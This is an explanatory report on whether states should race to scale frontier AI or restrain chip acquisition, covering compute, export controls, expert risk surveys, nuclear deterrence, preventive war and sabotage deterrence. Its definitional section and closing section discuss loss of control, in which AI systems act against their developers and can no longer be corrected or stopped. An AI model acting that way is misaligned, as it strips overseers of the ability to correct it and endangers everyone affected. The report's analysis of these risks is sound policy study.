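# Frontier AI scaling as national strategy: advantage, self-harm and the case for restraint in acquiring chips

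## Scaling, chips and the choice a state faces

Frontier AI scaling is the effort to make artificial intelligence more capable by using more computation, data and money. Private companies, chiefly in the United States and China, do most of this work. Governments now treat the results as a matter of national strategy, since a system that can write software and do research may also change military power, espionage and economic growth. A government can encourage its companies to scale, or it can hold back, for example by declining to acquire the most advanced computer chips, on which scaling depends. The better course for the state depends on how powerful AI will become, how dangerous it is and what rivals do, and specialists disagree about all three.

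### From compute to capability

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train the network on examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They measure the error in its output and adjust the weights to reduce it. In pre-training, the stage that needs the most calculation, they do this with billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

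Compute is the amount of calculation available for this work. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations in a training run at six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data, so doubling both requires about four times the compute. Developers pay for more compute because more data and computing power have steadily improved performance for at least a decade, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. No theory guarantees that this will continue. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows for lack of data or energy, continues at its recent rate, or speeds up dramatically because AI systems begin to do AI research.

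Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. Training takes a large amount before the model can be used, while inference takes a small amount for every question. Until recently, most gains in capability came from larger training runs. Developers now also get better answers by letting a model work through intermediate steps before it replies, which takes more compute per answer. A state's chips therefore limit how good a model it can train, how many copies it can run, and how hard a problem those copies can work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

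A state with few chips can stay close to the leaders at low cost through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. The method needs a stronger model to imitate, so it helps followers but cannot by itself produce a leader.

### Chips and the routes to them

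Training and inference consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors do too few of these multiplications at once, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), which do very many in parallel, or similar designs such as tensor processing units. A few firms, led by the American company Nvidia, make the best of these chips. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) compares Nvidia's H200, which Nvidia has since superseded, with the 910C, the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei. The H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch the numbers it works on.

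Quantity can make up for some of this. About 132 of the Huawei chips match the raw processing power of 100 H200s, though using more chips takes extra electricity and makes them harder to link together. Phillips-Robins and Tan therefore look at a country's total compute, meaning its stock of AI chips weighted by each chip's effectiveness. In April 2026 they put the American total at roughly ten times the Chinese one, with a likely range of nine to twelve. At a tenfold difference, a training run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take two and a half years on 10,000 of the same chips, and by then the side with more chips could have trained several newer models.

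Buying chips is the quickest way for a state to add to its stock, and it brings the best hardware, but the seller's government must allow the sale, and American rules on this have changed several times since 2022. Domestic production removes the need for permission to buy chips, but it requires manufacturing equipment that foreign governments may also withhold. Domestic output is also hard to estimate, even for specialists. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

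Renting means sending the work to a data centre abroad. The chips never cross the border, so a rule on shipping hardware does not by itself stop renting, but the owner of the data centre or its government can. Access to finished foreign models can be cut off in the same way. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Smuggling gets hardware past the exporter's rules, though Phillips-Robins and Tan regard the volumes as uncertain.

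Chips work for several years, so a decision to buy or refuse them still has effects after the policy behind it changes. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that had entered China before the tighter controls of 2023.

### What the chips might lead to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at rough parity with people across most cognitive tasks. Some writers set the bar higher, such as Rendall and colleagues, who compare AGI with the most competent humans. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. The transition from AGI to superintelligence could be quick if AI systems take over AI research, because each generation would then help build a better one. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and everyday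 practice. If the transition is quick, the first state to make it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.

Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. It differs from misuse, where the danger comes from a person whose wishes the system carries out. Loss of control does not require AI systems to be hostile to people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a well-known version of the argument from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom: humans depend on resources that a powerful system could use for something else. People could also lose control gradually, as their influence over one part of society after another declines until no one can reverse the change.

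How close any of this is depends partly on how fast AI improves, and recent progress has been fast. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that plan and use tools with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The same generation of systems could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still miscount the objects in a picture. By April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was beating human researchers at AI research decisions 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic also claimed that the model beat human researchers at a 40-hour time horizon and that its own staff felt about four times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which collects these figures, gives reasons to think the productivity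 claim is too high. The half-hour and 40-hour figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Newer models have followed, and in December Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197* named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest. The previous issue, *AI #196*, credits Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, though a newsletter is weak evidence for such a claim.

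### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In the most recent survey, from 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of them found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Almost half still expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. The sample was small, and each respondent had to decide what "major risk" meant.

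The most recent probability estimates for a defined AI catastrophe come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of forecasters who answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. If AI remains only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI comes to match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

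AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, found higher numbers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Respondents gave a median chance of 10%, double the 2023 median, that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%, and a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

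Some of the gap between the two surveys comes from their wording. The AI Impacts question counts a future in which machines rule over a healthy human population as a catastrophe, while the panel's does not. A low threshold for catastrophe can also raise estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to qualify as catastrophic.

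The survey results also depend on who answered. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in an earlier round because, as he told the reporter for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. The shortage of company staff may make them too low, judging by the insiders who have spoken publicly, though those insiders are not a random sample of their colleagues. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several: Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above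 10%; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% with no stated date; and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

A government cannot average such figures into one trustworthy number, and no record of past superintelligences exists to check them against. The panel judged catastrophe about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, both by 2050 and by 2100, and this comparison is probably the most useful result for choosing a strategy. It does not show how much one state could reduce the risk by slowing down, because the forecasters compared rates of progress for the whole world, and a single country's decision might change the global rate only a little.

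### Whose interest, and which question

Here, a state's interest covers the survival of the country and its people, its security against attack and coercion, and its prosperity. Suppose a country of 50 million people is deciding whether to buy a large batch of frontier chips, which would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth. If the state counts only its own citizens, it faces 50,000 expected deaths, which it may weigh against gains in income and defence. Among the world's roughly eight billion people, the expected deaths are eight million, and the gains go mostly to one country. The country's largest cloud company may want the chips regardless, because it would earn money from them this year and almost all the harm from a disaster would fall on others. The ruling party may want them to watch its opponents, even if they make the country no safer or richer.

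The median expert in Forecasting Research's survey saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040. A party that gained permanent power this way would benefit, but most of the country's citizens would not.

A state can develop frontier AI and acquire the chips for it as fast as possible, or it can go more slowly than it could. The question is which option it can expect to bring it more survival, security and prosperity, given the evidence it has about AI's power and danger and about how rivals will respond. Many governments also care about foreigners to some degree. Leaving that concern out makes restraint harder to defend, but an argument for restraint that succeeds without it would also apply to a government with no altruism.

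Writers and governments have given five main answers. The first is to race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The second is to build a lead, then give up some of it by slowing down when the systems become too dangerous to push further. The third is for rivals to slow or stop together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out one such plan, and in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools that deliberate pacing would need. The fourth is for a state to restrain itself alone, on the ground that the danger from its own systems outweighs what it would lose by falling behind. The fifth, held by those who regard AI as an ordinary technology, is to concentrate on diffusion, the spread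 of AI through the economy and the armed forces, and to buy or decline chips on the same commercial and security grounds as any other import.

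## What a state could gain by leading in AI

The case for racing has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is feasible soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. The first state to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. If we don't build it, a rival will.
4. We can keep it under control.
5. Therefore we should build it first.

The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected hundreds of millions of AGIs to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He argued that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought China was still in the race, and that reliably controlling such systems was an unsolved but solvable problem. In the chapter *The Free World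 Must Prevail*, he added that democracies need a "healthy lead", partly to leave themselves a margin for error.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a related plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" while offering a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage might be enough, because the coalition would use it to strike a bargain.

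Some of this has held up well since 2024. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's review of his forecasts, finds substantial support for most of his forecasts about computing and energy. For example, he expected AI to master a hard test of graduate-level science within a generation or two of models. The best score was about 60% when he wrote and 94% by May 2026. His political forecasts have mostly failed so far. The leading labs have not merged into a government project, Congress has not spent trillions, and the United States has loosened its export controls. The reviewer thinks his optimism about control has held up worst of all. In February 2026, *Winning the AI Race Could Be Bad*, from the newsletter Nonzero, still counted Amodei among those who want American AI to move at "warp speed".

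The successful forecasts predicted how fast AI would improve, so they support the premise that superintelligence is feasible soon. They do not show that the first state to build it would dominate the others. Mateusz points out that one can believe some possible AI system would give a superpower such dominance and still doubt that the United States can build it in time from its current position.

### When a lead would be decisive

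A cautious state could accept second place in the AI race if the winner gained only somewhat more than the runner-up. The argument for racing therefore depends mostly on the claim that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for a "decisive military advantage" over states without superintelligence.

The first is that superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. Suppose the leader's forces become 5% more effective every month, and its rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader is then about a third stronger, which is useful but not enough to dictate terms. If effectiveness doubles every month instead, the same six months make the leader 64 times stronger. Gradual progress also gives rivals time to see the danger and catch up or interfere before the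 lead becomes decisive.

The second condition is that superintelligence defeats existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. A state is not at its attacker's mercy if it can still destroy the attacker's cities, even after losing every battle. Katzke and Futerman assume, without trying to prove, that both conditions hold, and examine what would follow.

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to defeat nuclear deterrence. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety from invasion depended on its forces, economy and allies. A nuclear-armed country can devastate an enemy's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, about 2% of China's, and a far smaller economy than either, yet its nuclear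 weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can prevail.

To escape this situation, the leader in AI would need either a first strike that removes nearly all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. That takes thousands of steps, and nobody can test the whole operation in advance. The rival also has countermeasures, few of which require advanced AI. It can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its moves with a physical randomiser such as a coin toss, which even a superintelligence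 could not predict without information it has no way to get. To counter a missile shield, the rival can use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or small bombs smuggled into the leader's country beforehand.

Even a very effective first strike may still not be worth launching. If a rival has 400 warheads and the strike destroys 95% of them, the rival has 20 left, each able to devastate a city. Rodriguez, summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with the specialists Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, gives the ability to destroy 95% as an example of a capability that would leave the stakes unchanged. In the interview, Winter-Levy describes nuclear deterrence as a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on others.

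The best objections to Fearon are about speed. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* estimates that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader in AI could then quickly and cheaply build what it needs for a first strike, while countries with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* accepts that a defender can dig tunnels and deploy decoys fairly fast, but expects an attacker with better AI to counter them even faster. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that rivals have so far had time to protect their forces because weapons technology advanced slowly, and that automated military research might not leave them that time.

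Fearon replies by applying the sceptics' point about delay to weapons. A new design still needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions before it works in the field. The defender faces these delays too, but many of its countermeasures use technology it already has. A lead of a few months in AI models therefore seems too short to break a well-prepared deterrent. A leader that had already run automated factories for several years might be able to break one, and neither side of the debate has evidence that rules this out.

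Fearon's argument has two limits that matter for governments. He concedes that it would fail if AI made targeted mind control possible, though he finds that fanciful. The more practical limit is that it applies only to states with nuclear weapons, or with an ally willing to use them on their behalf. He accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might take territory from a country without such weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. So a lead in AI can be worth a lot even if it falls well short of world domination.

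### How long a lead lasts

A lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it, and theft can shorten it. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run without paying for it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a national project, asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the labs were handing China the key secrets of AGI "on a silver platter". Outsiders cannot check such claims, because successful spies stay hidden. If the claims are true, American progress also speeds up China's, and the United States should secure its labs before it accelerates AI development.

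A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. The United States has ten times as much total compute, so it could run about ten times as many copies of a model that both countries had. Theft therefore brings the two sides' best systems closer in capability, but the United States can still get more work done with them.

*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Graylin, 2026) puts the best Chinese models two to three months behind the best American ones, down from an earlier 12 to 14, and notes that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its chip controls. It also reports that the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. Most leading Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the figure also roughly indicates how far open models trail.

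His estimate is probably low. It compares released models, and a company may use a better one internally for months before releasing it. Graylin also cites a ranking from April 2026 in which four of the six most-used models were Chinese, but users choose models for their price as well as their ability. Mateusz quotes a forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, that put China about six months behind the systems American companies use internally. Neither estimate is a careful measurement, but together they suggest a lag of several months, far less than the years a leader would need to rebuild its armed forces around AI.

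Racing advocates reply that a small lead could grow. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the first group to automate AI research might widen its lead by improving its systems faster and faster. On Aschenbrenner's figure of a decade's progress in one year, a three-month head start would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. But the gap stays that wide only if the follower neither steals the results nor automates its own research soon afterwards. Graylin compares such a lead to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted four years.

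### Power from invention or from use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a rival account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that states gain power from a new technology mainly by using it widely, and that who invents it matters less. He and Allan Dafoe had applied a similar idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), an article on electricity and AI that Katzke and Futerman cite. The idea concerns general-purpose technologies, which have uses in nearly every industry but produce large gains only after firms retrain their workers and reorganise their work.

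Ding's account of how the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century shows the mechanism. British engineers had pioneered many of the machine tools that cut and shape metal, and Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers. These engineers took machine tools and the method of making interchangeable parts from gun factories and applied them to making sewing machines, bicycles and much else. Each industry that adopted the methods became more productive, and the combined effect on the economy was larger than the profit from any single invention. A rival could learn about a new tool from a drawing or a sample, but it needed many years to train a workforce that could use the tool across the economy.

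Something similar may be happening with AI. Graylin reports that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model. He also cites reports that officers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan recent operations against Iran. If the armed forces take a year to adopt a model, a three-month lead in the laboratory gives them little advantage. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are distributing cheaper models widely. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users.

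The theory is weaker for superintelligence. Unlike machine tools, advanced AI might help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a factory, training the staff and redesigning the production line. It would then spread faster, and being first would matter more. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spreads as gradually as Industrial Revolution technologies did, other states could keep up militarily. They expect a decisive advantage only from a much faster leap.

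A government that follows Ding's diffusion account wants enough compute to run good models in its hospitals, offices, factories and army, whereas a racing state wants to train a model better than anyone else's. It can compare frontier chips with older or domestic ones by the cost of each useful answer. Some smaller open models run on laptops and phones, but serving a hundred million daily users still takes a lot of compute. Even so, the state no longer needs the very best chip at any price, and spending on training engineers may bring a better return than another data centre.

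### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what a state would do if it won. In his scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, and China responds with a crash programme, now knowing that AGI can be built. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, seek international approval for air strikes on them, share the technology to placate China, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China catches up. Gwern wants advocates of racing to say which of these they expect a real government to do. Asking the AI for a better plan won't help if the only workable plans are ones the government would refuse to carry out.

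He compares this to the original Manhattan Project. The United States began building the bomb to beat Hitler to it, and carried on after it was clear that Germany had no serious rival project. The project's success gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build a bomb too. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early nuclear attack on Moscow, which in theory could have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to launch one.

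The best reply, outlined by IAPS, is that a state whose lead is growing could interfere with its rivals' AI development while it builds up its own economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. It would only have to keep its rivals behind until they could no longer compete, not conquer them. Aschenbrenner has a more peaceful aim, an American-led regime to stop superintelligence from spreading. Amodei would offer rivals a share of the benefits if they gave up competing.

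Mateusz doubts that the United States would use force or sabotage on the scale required. It did not strike Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s when those governments were acquiring nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, took years to prepare, and China has far more technical staff than Iran to defend its systems. An attack might also start the war that the lead was supposed to prevent.

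Offering a bargain is more believable, because governments often make bargains. But China would have little reason to accept one if it expected to catch up within three months. The winner would need a lead that China could see was growing quickly. So the reply to Gwern depends on the same rapid leap in capability that Katzke and Futerman list as a condition, and a state that doubts the leap has no good answer to his question.

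American strategists have not settled on an answer either. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that to prevail over China in technology, "Washington needs a clear definition of success". Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the government introduced its main controls on chip exports to China.

### Superintelligence or a plateau

Earlier in 2026 Sullivan had offered a method for choosing a strategy without knowing how AI will develop. He and Tal Feldman, who previously built AI systems for the US government, published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in the magazine Foreign Affairs in January. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question make eight possible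 worlds. The four in which China is racing show how much the best policy depends on the other two answers:

| AI progress | Copying | What leading is worth | Advice on US chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Possibly an enduring economic and military advantage | Tighten to the limit of what officials can enforce |
| Superintelligence | Easy | A short advantage, though being behind even briefly is dangerous | Use to buy time; useless if China has good chips of its own |
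| Levels off | Hard | A useful edge in a long innovation race | Keep, but avoid hindering the spread of American AI abroad |
| Levels off | Easy | Little, since advantage comes from spreading AI faster | Expect less benefit and possibly some harm |

Sullivan and Feldman would consider a new Manhattan Project in the first of these worlds and would make the spread of American AI abroad central to foreign policy in the last. They do not claim to know which world is real. They advise officials to choose the most likely one as a base case, test each policy against it, and then check how much damage the policy would do if the guess proved wrong. Policies that work in several worlds, or that a government can easily reverse, deserve some preference. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, likewise says that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on whether more compute keeps producing better results.

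The framework also explains a disagreement over chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there, a decision Sullivan called "nuts". Two months later, *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (Brookings, 2026) used Sullivan's own framework to defend the decision. It argued that scaling seemed to have stalled, so strict controls would cost American companies a large market without protecting a route to superintelligence. By April, the results of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on AI research decisions were hard to reconcile with a stall. Faster progress does not prove that superintelligence is close, and the case for looser controls could still rest on how easy AI is to copy. But a policy that depended on AI having levelled off needed to be reconsidered within weeks.

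If superintelligence is likely and hard to copy, frontier chips are worth a very high price to a country that buys them and is confident it can control what it builds. If AI progress levels off and copying is easy, the chips are closer to an ordinary industrial import. Most governments will think both outcomes are possible, so they should care about how easily they could change course later.

### Three gains that are easy to confuse

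Arguments about leading in AI often conflate three gains: an absolute benefit, a relative lead, and the denial of a rival's lead. Suppose two rival countries each have an economy of size 100. If both adopt AI and grow to 130, each has an absolute benefit of 30 and neither has a lead. If one grows to 110 and holds the other at 100, it has a lead of 10 but is poorer than in the first case. If it stays at 100 but stops its rival from reaching 130, its only gain is denying the rival a lead.

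A state can get much of the absolute benefit without being first. New medicines, cheaper software and better public services are worth having even if a neighbour has them too, and a late adopter can often get them from imported or open models. A relative lead, by contrast, disappears when the rival catches up, so its value depends on what the leader can do with it before then. Fearon's argument and the short lag of Chinese models are both reasons to doubt the gain from a relative lead.

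Denial does not require a state to lead. A tie, a secure nuclear force or an agreement that also restrains the rival is enough. Export controls work mainly by denial, since they reduce the rival's compute without adding to one's own. Aschenbrenner shifts from one aim to the other within a few lines. He warns that the free world's "very survival" is at stake, which is a reason to deny China a lead, and then asks whether democracies can keep their "preeminence", which means having a lead themselves. Denial is easier to justify to a cautious government, but it does not by itself require the government to lead.

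Buying frontier chips can help a state gain the absolute benefits of AI, deny rivals an advantage and take the lead itself, but to different degrees. A state that mainly wants the absolute benefits can often make do with older chips and more engineers. A state with a secure nuclear force already has much of the protection it would get from denying rivals an advantage. Only a state that wants the lead itself has a strong reason to insist on the best chips available.

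## What a race could cost the state that runs it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to lead in AI is self-defeating. They derive the danger from what advocates of racing believe: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that governments understand this, and that governments care above all about their own survival. Advocates can't dismiss the argument as alarmism about technology, because they already accept its most alarming premise, that one AI system could overpower a superpower's armed forces.

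On these assumptions, a state benefits from winning only if it finishes its project without provoking a war, keeps control of what it builds, and stops the few people in charge of the system from seizing power at home. A government could be fairly confident of managing each of these and still face roughly even odds of managing all three. If, hypothetically, it had an 80% chance of managing each, and the chances were independent, its chance of managing all three would be about 51%.

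### War with a frightened rival

If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have reason to see an American project to build it as a threat to their country's existence, and to act before it was finished, since afterwards they could do nothing. Katzke and Futerman think China might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that a limited attack would not lead to all-out nuclear war.

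The racing state could escape this danger if its rival did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but such a rival would not be racing, so the main reason to race against it would disappear. Secrecy might also work, but it would be hard to keep because the project would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers, all of which foreign intelligence services can watch. Even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

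Without good security, a rival can steal the research, keep up and erase the state's lead. Better security gives the rival more reason to attack, because it can no longer keep up through theft, and concentrating the project in a few guarded sites makes it easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. The game is weak evidence because its players don't face the consequences of a real war.

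A race could also lead to war by accident. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming first strike can make a state quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear is unfounded. So even if Fearon is right that AI can't defeat nuclear deterrence, which makes a lead worth less, the race is still dangerous as long as some leaders believe it can. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might go into a war expecting to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI shortens the time for military decisions, leaders will have less chance to catch an error or calm a crisis over a hotline.

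The main objection to the preventive-war argument is that attacking a nuclear-armed country also endangers the attacker's survival. Suppose Chinese leaders regard subjugation and nuclear war as equally bad, and see a 30% chance that the American project ends in subjugation. A strike would halve that chance but bring a 20% risk of nuclear war. Their total risk of disaster would then be 32%, slightly worse than if they waited. But if they put the chance of subjugation at 80%, the same strike would cut their total risk to 52%. A rational rival might therefore attack only if it thought the project was likely to succeed.

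*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash for the American research organisation RAND, sets out the variables that make a preventive war more or less likely. Burdette and Demelash are among those who doubt that one is likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses RAND's work in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). According to Clark, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, which leaves experts unsure how much to tell policymakers about it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders will believe in powerful AI soon. They expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

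A racing state can worsen its rival's fears by what it says. In his essay, Amodei looked forward to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the American dominance that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. A Chinese planner who took this seriously would move closer to the 80% case.

Some specialists think a faster race could make war less likely. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve strategic stability by shortening the period when nobody knows what AI can do, which might be the most dangerous time. But a rival that learned for certain that it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have more reason to attack than before.

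### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter their rivals from aggressive bids for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could start with spying and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

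Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy, and think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They recommend that states make clear which projects would provoke an attack, and that they build data centres far from cities, to keep any conflict limited. If they are right, a racing state could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that its rivals then disable, while a state that held back would have some protection against domination without leading.

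Many specialists doubt that the threat would work so neatly. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 reply by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that AI deterrence isn't like nuclear deterrence. One difference is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before a project crosses a line that nobody can locate precisely. A saboteur that acts too early risks a war over an ordinary data centre, and one that acts too late has already lost.

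Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons for doubt:

- Bombing a data centre does not stop progress in algorithms and chips. As both improve, a state will eventually be able to train dangerous systems without the large sites that make good targets.
- AI may help defenders fix weaknesses in their software and catch infiltrators. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, only missiles are left.
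- The deterrent works only if leaders on both sides already believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous or decisive. A leader who didn't believe this would not expect an attack and might go ahead.
- A state might wrongly conclude that its rival was hiding a forbidden project in a particular building, and fire on it.

They still think deterrence deserves study, because even a temporary halt would give researchers and governments time to prepare. They can't say whether a sabotage regime or an open race is more likely to end in nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. A racing state is badly placed whether or not sabotage works. If it does, rivals can probably stop the state's project with little effort. If only missiles work, a rival frightened enough to act has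 no milder option.

### Losing control of the system

Even if the state avoids war, it still has to control the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the racing advocate's assumptions hold, loss of control is both more likely and more severe than it would otherwise be, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. It would be more severe almost by definition, because a system that can defeat foreign armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it.

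The conditions that would give a state a decisive advantage may also make it more likely to lose control of its AI systems. Such an advantage depends on a very fast rise in capability, perhaps because AI systems are improving themselves. Control methods that work on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, and a fast rise leaves little time to invent new ones. A race adds to the risk by drawing researchers and computing power away from work on control.

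An advocate of racing can fairly reply that a powerful system need not be disobedient. The best safety research may also require the most advanced models, both to study and to assist with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this reply seriously because several AI companies have built their safety plans on it. If it is right, a state that slows its AI development also slows its safety research.

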